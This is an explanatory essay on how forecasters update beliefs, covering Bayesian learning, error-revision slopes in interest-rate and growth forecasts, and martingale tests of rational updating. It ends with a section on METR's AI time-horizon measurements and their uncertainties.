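The shocks η and ω are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets their overall size. The parameter s is the share of the variance of new shocks that is permanent. The rest fades, with a fraction ρ of x remaining after each quarter. This is the local level model with noise that fades gradually instead of vanishing after one period. A forecaster who knew everything would forecast μ(t) + ρ^h × x(t) for h quarters ahead. In fact the forecaster sees only y, and has to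 learn ρ, s and σ while working out how much of today's rate is permanent.

The forecaster starts learning in the spring of 1951, just after the Federal Reserve stopped holding rates down to make government debt cheaper. The prior for ρ is centred on 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the prior for s has a mean of 0.09. The forecaster therefore starts out expecting most movements in interest rates to be temporary and to fade by half in about eight months, and updates these beliefs using only the interest rate.

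Rates then rose until the early 1980s and fell for almost as long. The forecaster gradually concluded that rate movements last longer than it had thought, and its estimate of ρ reached about 0.9 by the end of the sample. Meanwhile, its forecasts went wrong in much the same way as the professionals' did. Both kept expecting rates to climb back towards normal when the Federal Reserve cut them in 1985–87, and again in 1991–93 and 2001–03.

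In the 2021 version of Farmer and colleagues' paper, the model's error-revision slopes are 0.38, 0.55 and 0.88, compared with 0.23, 0.34 and 0.62 in the survey. Both sets of slopes are positive and increase with the horizon, but the model underreacts more than the professionals, by amounts that sampling error could explain. In the 2023 revision, the model also produces average errors of −0.15 to −0.51 points, compared with −0.18 to −0.70 in the survey.

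The model does worse when forecasters had information beyond past rates. Between 2012 and 2015, the Federal Reserve announced that it would keep its rate near 0.25% for several years. Professional forecasters took this into account, but the model could not because it uses only past rates.

### Why the sign depends on the prior

Suppose a rate is at its long-run mean and then rises by 1 point. Ada thinks 80% of what remains of the rise carries over from each quarter to the next, but the true figure is 90%. She calculates correctly from her belief and raises her forecast for three quarters ahead by 0.8³, or 0.51 points, but on average the rate will be 0.73 points higher. Her forecast is too low by 42% of her revision, and a researcher would say she underreacts. If she believed 90% and the truth were 80%, the same calculation would raise her forecast by 0.73 points. Her forecast would be too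 high by 30% of her revision, and she would seem to overreact.

The mistake also compounds with the horizon. If forecasters believe persistence is 80% when it is 90%, the shortfall is 13% of the revision one quarter ahead, 27% two quarters ahead and 42% three quarters ahead. Underestimating persistence would therefore produce slopes that increase with the horizon, like those for Treasury bills.

Farmer and colleagues' simulations, with 500 artificial histories of 275 quarters for each case, show how large the effect can be.

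| Centre of the prior for persistence | True persistence | Average error-revision slopes, one to three quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.18, 0.32, 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | −0.52, −0.55, −0.53 |

Forecasts of economic growth show the opposite sign at long horizons. In the US Congressional Budget Office's yearly forecasts from 1976 to 2019, the error-revision slope is close to zero at horizons of one and two years, but −1.63 at four years and −1.46 at five. The Mincer–Zarnowitz slope falls from 0.94 at one year to −0.42 at four years, so growth tended to be lower when the office had forecast four years earlier that it would be higher.

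The same false belief can cause both overreaction and underreaction. Suppose GDP drops 2% below its old path. A forecaster who thinks the drop is temporary expects the economy to catch up, and raises the growth forecasts for the next few years by 2 points in total. If half the drop is permanent, only 1 point of extra growth arrives. The growth forecasts overshoot by half their revision, a slope of −0.5, which is overreaction. But the forecaster also leaves the long-run forecast of the level of GDP unchanged when it should fall by 1%, which is underreaction. Whether a researcher finds overreaction or underreaction can therefore depend on whether the survey asks about growth or levels.

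The Congressional Budget Office expected a catch-up after the recession of 2008–09, but growth stayed modest. Farmer and colleagues gave a Bayesian forecaster a model in which some shocks to GDP are permanent and others fade, and obtained slopes of −0.78 and −1.22 at four and five years. The fit is looser than for interest rates. Two years ahead, the Bayesian's growth forecasts are too high by 1.65 points on average, compared with only 0.27 for the office's. The sample contains fewer than nine separate five-year periods, so one or two recessions can determine the long-horizon slopes.

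### Learning that takes longer than a career

The simulated forecasters were slow to learn from their repeated errors, even over 70 years, partly because they had to tell two kinds of persistence apart. A rate may stay high for three years because of a temporary movement that fades slowly (a high ρ) or a permanent one (a high s). Both imply similar movements from quarter to quarter but very different rates ten years later, and 70 years contain few ten-year periods.

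In the simulation with too low a prior for persistence (ρ), the prior had a standard deviation of 0.1, so the true value of 0.95 was 5.5 standard deviations from its centre. This distance isn't the main reason for the delay in learning. When Farmer and colleagues kept the same prior for ρ but almost eliminated permanent movements, and the forecasters knew this, learning was much faster, though it still took decades.

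These forecasters also can't improve by studying their past errors. They have already used the same data to update their beliefs, and at every date they expect their future errors to show no pattern. This holds only while they trust their model. A forecaster who also compared the model with rival models, as Ba's learner does, might ask why the errors had been correlated for twenty years.

### Was the prior chosen to fit?

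Nobody recorded what forecasters believed in 1951, so Farmer and colleagues searched for the prior whose forecasts best reproduced the test results. They adjusted four numbers to match more than two dozen regression coefficients, which weakens the objection that such a search will always find a prior that excuses the errors. But coefficients for neighbouring horizons are closely related, so the data provide far fewer than two dozen independent checks.

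Farmer and colleagues defend the prior on two grounds. It is spread over a wide range of values, so the forecaster isn't stubborn. It also fits the history that people knew in 1951. Except in wartime, the United States had been on a gold or silver standard for most of its existence, and the yield on British perpetual government bonds had never gone above 6% between 1727 and 1951, so a forecaster had little reason to expect what happened over the next sixty years.

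However, the search doesn't identify a unique prior. The 2021 version centred the prior for persistence on 0.60 and the 2023 revision centred it on 0.76, with almost identical results. The revision also reports results under other priors.

| | One quarter ahead | Two quarters | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Prior fitted to the test results (2023) | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
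| Prior fitted to the forecasts and bond yields themselves | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.28 |
| Nearly flat prior | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Prior set with hindsight | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

A nearly flat prior gives about the same slopes as the fitted one, which supports the theory because it shows that Farmer and colleagues did not need to tailor the prior to get underreaction. But the hindsight prior, which starts in 1951 with roughly the beliefs that the model's forecaster reached by 2019, gives almost as much underreaction. This counts against the theory, because the hindsight prior should have removed most of the underreaction if a wrong prior were the whole cause.

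Farmer and colleagues' model is probably part of the cause. A forecaster with a nearly flat prior predicts almost no change, so the errors are close to the changes in the rate. The correlation between one quarter's error and the next is 0.35, which suggests that interest rates moved in runs, with rises following rises and falls following falls. The model implies the opposite pattern, because temporary movements fade, so a forecaster who uses it will underreact during a run whatever the prior. In the simulations, where the model was true, a well-centred prior gave a one-quarter slope averaging 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so a slope of 0.34 would have been very unusual. But the simulated rates had steady volatility, and a few very volatile quarters around 1980 may have made the real slopes less reliable.

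The choice of prior matters more for bond yields. If a long-term bond yield is the market's forecast of future short-term rates plus a constant, then long yields should rise after periods when they are unusually far above short ones. The regression slope should be 1, but in the data it ranges from −0.91 to −2.75, depending on the length of the bond. Forecasts from the fitted prior imply slopes close to the data, from −1.21 to −2.55. The nearly flat prior gives −4.95 to −16.71, and the hindsight prior gives about −1 for every length. Bond yields therefore support the fitted prior, although that prior was chosen partly to match them, and many economists explain the same yields by changes in the reward that investors demand for risk.

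A flat prior would not have made the forecasts more accurate. Simulated forecasts with the fitted prior and with a nearly flat one have virtually the same mean squared error, and both have a root mean squared error about 3% lower than the professionals'. Some of that small advantage may come from timing, since the simulated forecasts use the average rate for the whole quarter, while the professionals respond in the middle of it.

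Farmer and colleagues also tried letting the forecaster reset the belief about permanent shocks in 1990, to represent growing trust in the Federal Reserve's promise of low inflation. The reset helped the model match other features of bond yields. This explanation is historically plausible, but the new belief does not come from applying Bayes' rule to the old belief and past rates. A theory that allows a reset whenever the fit is poor could explain any record of errors.

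### Slopes that change from decade to decade

The inflation forecasts that Tabor and Frydman studied had an error-revision slope of about 1.1 in the 1970s and almost none from 1980 to 2019. These two estimates alone are weak evidence of a change, because the first is so uncertain that the gap between them is only about 1.7 standard errors. Tabor and Frydman therefore also used a statistical procedure to search for the dates of any breaks. Tabor reports in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* that the slope was significantly positive only from the second quarter of 1972 to the first quarter of 1974. The positive slope for the whole period, which earlier researchers had treated as established, seems to come mainly from the 1970s. The slope was positive again in 2020–21, but that estimate rests on eight observations.

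Slow learning could produce this sequence. Forecasters who were used to short bursts of inflation would have underreacted when inflation became persistent, and stopped underreacting once they had learned that it was persistent. Limited information explains the sequence less easily, because if people pay more attention when inflation is high and volatile, their information should have been best in the 1970s and the slope smallest. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko report that the way people form expectations varies with economic conditions, so attention may still be part of the explanation. A fixed tendency to overreact can't explain the sequence unless something else changed, such as how persistent inflation was.

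The sign can also change within a single episode. Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, studied Blue Chip forecasts of US output after oil supply news that raised oil prices. Forecasters expected the current situation to continue. Suppose a shock lowers output by 0.2% in the first quarter, 0.6% in the second and 1% in the third, after which output recovers. Someone who always expects the current shortfall to last will be too optimistic at first and too pessimistic once the recovery starts. A researcher would find underreaction followed by overreaction, but might find neither after pooling the two phases in one regression.

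Cai explains the pattern with Bayesian learning. People see income change but can't tell whether the cause is temporary or lasting. If they mistake a temporary boost for a lasting one, they spend more, which raises everyone's income. People who fully understood this feedback would allow for it. Cai assumes people use a simplified model that omits part of the feedback, so they take the extra income as confirmation that the boost was lasting. Each update follows Bayes' rule, but the model is wrong and they never revise it. By the three standards for rationality, they update coherently but fail to check their model.

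Cai's theory applies to the whole economy, where people's beliefs help create the data they learn from. It would be hard to test on a series like the fibre network's, where forecasts don't affect the outcome. The evidence also comes from average forecasts, so it doesn't show whether individual forecasters extrapolate this way or the pattern emerges from averaging.

### Data that separate the explanations

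The most useful additional data are forecasts of several series by the same person. Rational learning should leave predictable errors mainly in series that are hard to learn, which are usually the persistent ones, whose movements last a long time. Bordalo and colleagues instead find that overreaction is stronger in the less persistent series. This pattern is better evidence of bias than the negative slopes themselves, and it agrees with the laboratory experiments. Treasury bill rates fit the learning account better, since they are persistent and individuals underreact to them.

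Comparing slopes across several horizons helps to separate limited information from a false belief about persistence. In the example with contractors, suppose the change they report will fade over the following years. The analysts' average estimate of the change is half what it should be, and the part they have included fades at the same rate as the part they have missed, so the consensus slope is the same at every horizon. A false belief about persistence makes the slope change with the horizon, as it did for Ada. The Treasury bill slopes increase with the horizon from 0.23 to 0.62 for the consensus and from 0.05 to 0.29 for individuals, which favours the false-belief explanation. The consensus slopes have standard errors of 0.12 to 0.16, so the increase is suggestive but not decisive.

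Errors that shrink with experience would be evidence of learning, but researchers have to decide whether to measure the experience of individual forecasters or of the profession. The median forecaster stays in the surveys for only about 16 quarters, far too short to learn how interest rates behave over decades. The Bayesian who starts in 1951 represents a whole profession that passes on its beliefs. On this account, a newcomer and a veteran in 2005 should make similar errors, because both could study the same fifty years of data. Both should also do better than forecasters did in 1985 if the process behind interest rates has stayed the same. If the errors come from a habit that practice corrects, veterans should do better than newcomers in the same quarter. The Survey of Professional Forecasters gives each anonymous forecaster an identifying number, so researchers can make both comparisons.

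## Probability forecasts over time and revisions stated in advance

Surveys of inflation and interest rates mostly ask for one number for each future date. In forecasting tournaments and betting markets, people instead give the probability that something will happen and revise it as news arrives. Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, an outsider can judge whether it moves too much without knowing the news.

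### No expected change of mind

Suppose Ben gives a 30% chance that the fibre network will reach 130 thousand homes within two years, but expects to say 50% next month whatever happens. His reason for expecting this is already a reason to say 50%, so he should say it today. A Bayesian's probability p(t) must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold next, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

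E[p(t+1)] = p(t)

Here E is the average given everything the forecaster knows at time t. This requirement is called the martingale property, or Bayes plausibility when it applies to a single piece of news.

The property restricts only the average revision, so the direction of the next revision can be predictable. Suppose a storm has a 5% chance of cutting the network's main cable each month. At the start of the year, the chance of a cut within twelve months is 46%. It falls to 43% after a quiet month and jumps to 100% after a cut. A Bayesian is therefore 95% sure of lowering the forecast by about 3 points next month, but the 5% chance of raising it by 54 points offsets this, and the average revision is zero.

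This distinction matters in arguments about AI. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, describes people who become much more worried about AI each time a better model comes out. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But people who already expect the next model to worry them more should worry more now. A forum post, *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, argues that a slow, steady rise in someone's probability isn't always this mistake. The cable forecast supports that argument, since a Bayesian should expect many small moves one way when the alternative is a rare large move the other way.

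### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use the martingale property to test whether people update their beliefs rationally. They measure the uncertainty in a probability forecast p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a Bayesian who is right about how news arises, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

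The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast goes from p to p′, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

By the martingale property, p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive on average when forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%, and negative when they tend to drift away. *Martingale Score*, a study of reasoning in large language models, uses the same property to look for entrenched beliefs, which it treats as a departure from unpredictable updating.

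Suppose a forecaster's probabilities that the network will reach 130 thousand homes are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7 and then 1.0 once it does. The movement is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.59. Uncertainty falls from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to zero, so the forecaster moves 2.8 times as much as a Bayesian would on average.

This path alone proves nothing. If the news at each step either settles the question or moves the forecast to the next number on the path, the martingale property determines the probability of every possible path.

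| Path | Probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0 | 50% | 0.09 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 1 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 17.9% | 0.29 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 1 | 5% | 0.59 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0 | 2.1% | 0.99 |

The average movement is exactly 0.21, but a perfect Bayesian still follows the jumpy path one time in twenty. A single path must move much more than that one to be suspicious regardless of what the news was like. Under one of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, a Bayesian who starts at 0.3 has at most a 5% chance of a movement above about 2.5. Too little movement in a single path is never suspicious, because tiny steps are common in some processes, such as the cable forecast in a year without storms.

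The test therefore needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who start at 50% and raise the likelihood ratio of each signal to the power 1.2, a moderate overreaction. The test detected them 62% of the time with 100 questions, but only 10% with ten.

### Tournaments, baseball and betting

In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of forecasts.

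| Forecasts | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm that forecasts baseball games play by play | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. People whose forecasts moved a lot in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts. So a lasting personal trait seems to be involved, but it need not be overreaction to news, because in Augenblick and Rabin's simulations the forecasts of people who slightly discounted their earlier evidence also moved about 14% too much.

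Careless answers could also add movement, especially since the organisers paid the volunteers for taking part and not for accuracy. But random error could explain the whole excess only if its standard deviation were about 13 percentage points when the true belief was 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

The baseball result is a useful warning that forecasts can move too little without any psychological bias. FanGraphs bases its win probabilities on how often teams won from similar positions over roughly the previous ten years. If teams that are well ahead now win more often than they used to, these probabilities are too close to 50% and later drift away from it. They then move too little, even though the algorithm records every play correctly.

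Betfair's result is close to 1, and it falls to 1.01 when the smallest trades are excluded. But an average near 1 can hide biases that cancel out. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in the laboratory and in betting and financial markets, so a researcher who pools weak and strong evidence might find no bias.

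### Failing the test with perfect updating

Molavi notes in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (2021) that martingale tests, like Bayes plausibility, can fail people who update correctly but are wrong about how the news arises. The people who phone contractors can show how large this effect is.

Suppose 30% of networks have sped up, and Ada and Ben know this. For each network they ask a contractor, whose answer is right 65% of the time, and later they learn the truth. Ada thinks contractors are right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she moves from 30% to 63% after an encouraging answer and to 10% after a discouraging one. Over many networks her average movement is 0.286 instead of 0.21, an excess of 36%. Ben knows that contractors are right only 65% of the time, but he overreacts to their answers and reaches the same probabilities as Ada, so his excess is also 36%.

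The tournament result is ambiguous in the same way. A general belief that news is more informative than it is could explain excess movement across 291 varied events, though a wrong view of one country's politics can't.

Forecasters can fail the test even if they receive no news before the outcome. If they give 30% to events that happen half the time and keep that forecast until the outcome is known, their movement averages 0.29, an excess of 38%. If the events happen only a tenth of the time, it averages 0.13, a shortfall of 38%. This matters for any period in which the world changes faster or more slowly than most people expected.

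But the test can miss a badly wrong belief. A first move from 50% never counts against the forecaster, because 2p − 1 is zero there. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who updated correctly but started at 60% instead of the correct 50%, the test rejected them about 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject a perfect forecaster by chance.

### Betting against a model

Another kind of martingale test checks whether the forecaster's model fits the data at all. In this test, a hypothetical gambler starts with £1 and bets against the forecaster at the odds each forecast implies. If the forecasts are right, the gambler's money stays at £1 on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. An outsider can therefore check the gambler's money after every observation without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

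Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance each year that the network will add more than 3 thousand homes, and the gambler's rival model gives 80%. The gambler multiplies their money by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 after each year above 3 thousand and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 after each year below. Seven years in a row above 3 thousand would turn £1 into about £27. The gambler's money is the likelihood ratio between the two models, which Ba's learner also uses to decide when to switch.

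In *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Ng and Ciletti (2026) use such gamblers to monitor an algorithm that predicts the next symbol in a sequence by averaging over many models of how each symbol depends on recent ones. When a gambler gets rich, the process may have changed, the true process may never have been among the algorithm's models, or both. A single test can't distinguish these cases, so they run several with different betting strategies.

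Some gamblers bet only on how surprising each symbol is and ignore the order of the surprises. Ng and Ciletti prove that, for this particular algorithm, such a gambler can win after an initial learning period only if the process has changed. If one does win, the algorithm should start learning again from scratch. If the winning gamblers look for patterns over time, the algorithm should instead consider longer stretches of the past.

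That proof requires knowing exactly how the algorithm learns, and nobody knows this about a human forecaster. A gambler who bets against Ada and Ben's identical forecasts would win the same amount from each, so the winnings can't distinguish between them. But the bet does set a date by which a forecaster should have doubted the model, which helps us judge whether the forecaster is willing to check it.

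### Questions to ask before the data arrive

Bohren and Hauser's theorem justifies asking Ada and Ben for a belief forecast before the figures come in. A few further questions narrow down the possible explanations.

| Ask the forecaster for | What the answer helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Every model they are considering, and a probability for each | Whether a large revision comes from the prior |
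| A range for the next figure under each model | How noisy they think the series is, and so how much one figure should move them |
| The forecast they would make after each of several possible next figures | Whether they misjudge the evidence in advance or only when it arrives |
| Forecasts for invented series with more or less noise | Whether they adapt to the process or follow a fixed habit |
| Forecasts for the same figures under another name | Whether they are using beliefs about the subject |

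The ranges also help test revisions. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of point forecasts, however jumpy, is very likely for some Bayesian, because the forecaster may have been expecting even larger swings. The movement test works if forecasters also state a variance. If a forecaster's initial standard deviation is 2, measured in thousands of homes, the squared revisions should add up to 4 on average by the time the figure is known.

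An outsider can also learn about planned revisions by asking forecasters for the chance of a run, such as two good years in a row. Suppose two forecasters each give a 50% chance of a good year, meaning that the network adds more than 3 thousand homes. The first thinks every year is a coin toss, so they give two good years in a row a 25% chance. The second thinks the yearly chance is either 20% or 80% and considers them equally likely, so they give the run a 34% chance. After one good year, the second forecaster must raise the chance of another to 0.34/0.5 = 68%, while the first should stay at 50%. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, show in general that the average belief about such a rate doesn't determine the chance of a run.

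Relabelling the data tests whether a forecast depends on beliefs about the subject. The outsider could show the network's nine figures again, but as the output of a computer program whose average growth never changes. The best forecast is then 122 plus the average addition of 2.75, or 124.75. Ada forecast 125.6 for the real network because she knows that companies hire crews, so she should forecast 124.75 for the program. If Ben still forecasts 125.6, his belief about networks can't be the reason.

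The new label must not add distracting details. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) presented the same kind of probability task either as a draw from an urn or as a story, and found that irrelevant details systematically changed people's beliefs. A difference between two labels may therefore come from the wording. Using several labels, including a plain one, reduces this risk.

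### A template for planned and actual revisions

Suppose the network now carries 100 units of traffic a day, and Ada, Ben and Cleo agree on two models. Under slow growth, traffic doubles once a year on average, and under fast growth it doubles twice. They give slow growth a 70% chance and fast growth 30%. They also agree that each year's growth varies randomly, with a standard deviation of half a doubling.

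If traffic grows by x doublings next year, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of fast growth by exp((x − 1.5)/0.5²). The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, so the outsider can work out the correct revision for any value of x in advance.

| Traffic next year | Chance of fast growth by Bayes' rule | Doublings expected in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 283 | 30% | 1.30 |
| 400 | 76% | 1.76 |

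The outsider can also check whether the planned revisions are consistent. The agreed models give a 36% chance that traffic will exceed 283. A forecaster who learns only that it did should move to 69%, and one who learns only that it didn't should move to 7%. Weighted by their chances, these average 30%, which equals the current forecast, as the martingale property requires. Someone who plans to move to 60% in the first case and 25% in the second has made a mistake even before the traffic is known, because those revisions average 38%.

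Suppose traffic reaches 400. In this table, γ is the actual change in a forecaster's probability divided by the change Bayes' rule prescribes, so Ben's is (90 − 30)/(76 − 30), or 1.3. The last column gives the noise level at which each actual revision would have been correct.

| | Planned chance of fast growth | Actual chance | γ | Noise that would justify the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 76% | 76% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
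| Ben | 76% | 90% | 1.3 | 0.41 |
| Cleo | 50% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.77 |

Ada did what her model implies. If traffic growth now slows, the outsider should question Ada's two models or their weights rather than how she updated. Ben planned correctly but revised his forecast too much when he saw the figure. Cleo kept to her plan, but the plan doesn't fit the noise level she stated.

Ben could again say that he had thought the noise was smaller, this time 0.41. With only eight years of past growth, an estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12, so 0.41 is plausible. But less noise makes low figures more informative as well as high ones. With noise of 0.41, he should plan to drop to 2% if traffic reaches only 200. If he had planned to drop only to 15%, he would have been treating the noise as 0.75 for low figures and 0.41 for high ones, and no single noise level could justify both revisions.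 The outsider should therefore ask in advance how Ben would respond to low and high figures, even though only one figure will arrive.

One revision is still weak evidence, because people round their answers and make mistakes. If Ben's γ is above 1 on a dozen series with different noise levels, the case for overreaction is much stronger.

### When answers given in advance mislead

People often find it hard to say how they would react to something that hasn't happened. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) reports an online experiment in which participants judged which of two bags a coloured ball came from. Some saw the ball first. Others said beforehand what they would believe after each possible colour, and their answers were a third further from Bayes' rule than those of participants who had seen the ball, mostly because they planned to react too little. Participants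 who had to imagine only one colour made errors more than 50% larger than those of participants who had seen the ball.

A forecaster who revises further than planned may therefore be correcting a plan that was too cautious. In an experiment by Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann, which Bohren and Hauser cite, participants learned correctly from their own past work but underestimated beforehand how much they would learn. So the outsider should judge a revision mainly against the calculation from the stated models, and use the plan to find out where a mistake began. Asking about high and low figures on the same screen may help. In Aina and colleagues' experiment, comparing the two colours removed the extra error when both were equally informative, but not otherwise.

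Seeing an event can also show people something they had failed to work out. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020) discusses a voting experiment in which a participant's vote mattered only if the computers' votes made it decisive. Most participants didn't allow for this in advance, but someone who sees how the computers voted may well realise it. Similarly, a forecaster who sees traffic quadruple may realise for the first time that the company must have bought new equipment. The forecaster then has an honest reason to depart from the planned revision, despite having overlooked something when making the plan.

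Other forecasters will answer strategically. Someone who wants to look consistent might state a very wide range, so that almost any revision seems reasonable, or stick to a published plan after it has stopped making sense. Paying for accuracy helps if the payment depends on both the ranges and the conditional forecast for the figure that is actually released. Keeping the answers sealed until afterwards reduces the pressure to defend them in public.

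Forecasters may also invent a model after the fact. If Ben explains his 90% by saying he had always suspected a third, faster kind of growth, the outsider should still score that revision against the two models Ben listed. The third model may be a good idea, and Ben can add it to his list with a date and a weight so that it counts for the next figure.

The template fails when a figure is very unlikely under both models. Suppose traffic doubles four times in a year, to 1,600. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of fast growth rises above 99.9%, because the figure was even less likely under slow growth. But even under fast growth, a figure this high had only about a 3 in 100,000 chance. A sensible forecaster would doubt both models, and the template would mark that doubt as an error.

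It helps to reserve some probability for "something else" from the start. Suppose the forecasters give it 5%, shrink the other weights in proportion, and assume that under it any growth between zero and six doublings is equally likely. If traffic reaches 400, this hardly matters, since fast growth gets 74% instead of 76%. If traffic reaches 1,600, "something else" rises to 99%. The forecaster then has reason to look for a new model, but no indication of what it should be. Without this reserve, there is no correct revision after an event that has zero probability under every listed model, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. *Inertial Updating* (2023) compares several rules for such cases. They don't all give the same result, so the outsider would have to choose one before calling anyone biased.

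## What AI capability and compute data can decide

To judge a revision, an outsider needs a list of rival models and an idea of how noisy the data are. Among AI data series, the time horizon comes closest to offering both. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, has published it since March 2025. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Horizons have recently grown faster than their long-run average rate, so anyone who extends the series has to judge, as with the fibre network, whether the recent pace is noise or a lasting shift.

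Such a forecast can fail because METR mismeasured some of the systems, because the forecaster fitted the wrong curve to the measurements, or because the horizon doesn't track the work people care about. Testing more systems reduces the harm from measurement errors and slowly narrows the choice of curve, but it doesn't help if the measure leaves out most real work.

### From task results to a time horizon

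According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each AI system's results. In early 2026 the suite had about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, with human completion times from a second to more than 20 hours. METR times engineers on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

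Each AI system then attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR models the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t))).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The number β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

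For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, so β is about 0.6. The fitted curve gives a 98% chance of success on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks.

The last step is to fit a straight line to log h against release date. The line's slope gives the doubling time, which METR first estimated at about seven months for systems released since 2019.

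### How wrong one horizon can be

METR measures the uncertainty in its horizon estimates by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data and refitting the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The intervals widened because the best systems were passing nearly every task, and few tasks were long enough to show where those systems begin to fail.

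METR has also estimated how much its own choices matter for the strongest systems.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Choice of success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |

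The published intervals include only the first of these. The choice of curve matters because AI systems sometimes fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so fitting them flattens the whole curve and raises the 50% horizon. When METR recalculated the horizon for Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though that performance would be strictly better.

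The human times are also imprecise. About 80% of individual attempts come within a factor of 3 of a task's typical time, and about 80% of expert estimates come within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful attempts narrows the factor of 3 to about 1.6, but most of the longest tasks have only estimates. The largest values in noisy data are usually too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 to about 7.6 hours, which METR considers very uncertain.

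### Why the doubling time holds up better

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of around two seconds, about 13 doublings below that of Opus 4.5. If the estimate for Opus 4.5 is wrong by a factor of 2, the total changes by one doubling, or 8%. An error that scales every task length by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend with METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed task lengths. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less robust. Their intervals widened by 14%, counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

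One possible bias in the estimated doubling time remains untested. If METR's stronger engineers worked on the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the estimated doubling time would be too long. Overestimating the length of long tasks would make it too short.

Measurement errors matter much more over short periods. Horizons went from about 1 hour in March 2025 to about 12 hours eleven months later, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.1 months. If the later figure is wrong by a factor of 2, the doubling time could be anything from 2.4 to 4.3 months. METR's researchers trust the long-run slope, but one of them, Tom Cunningham, has pointed out that systematic errors in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. A forecaster can therefore have good reason to be sure that horizons grow exponentially, but not to be sure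 of the 2025 acceleration.

### The November 2026 update

METR's latest estimate is a doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public systems at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. These systems usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

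METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found improvement on the tasks that are hard to score.

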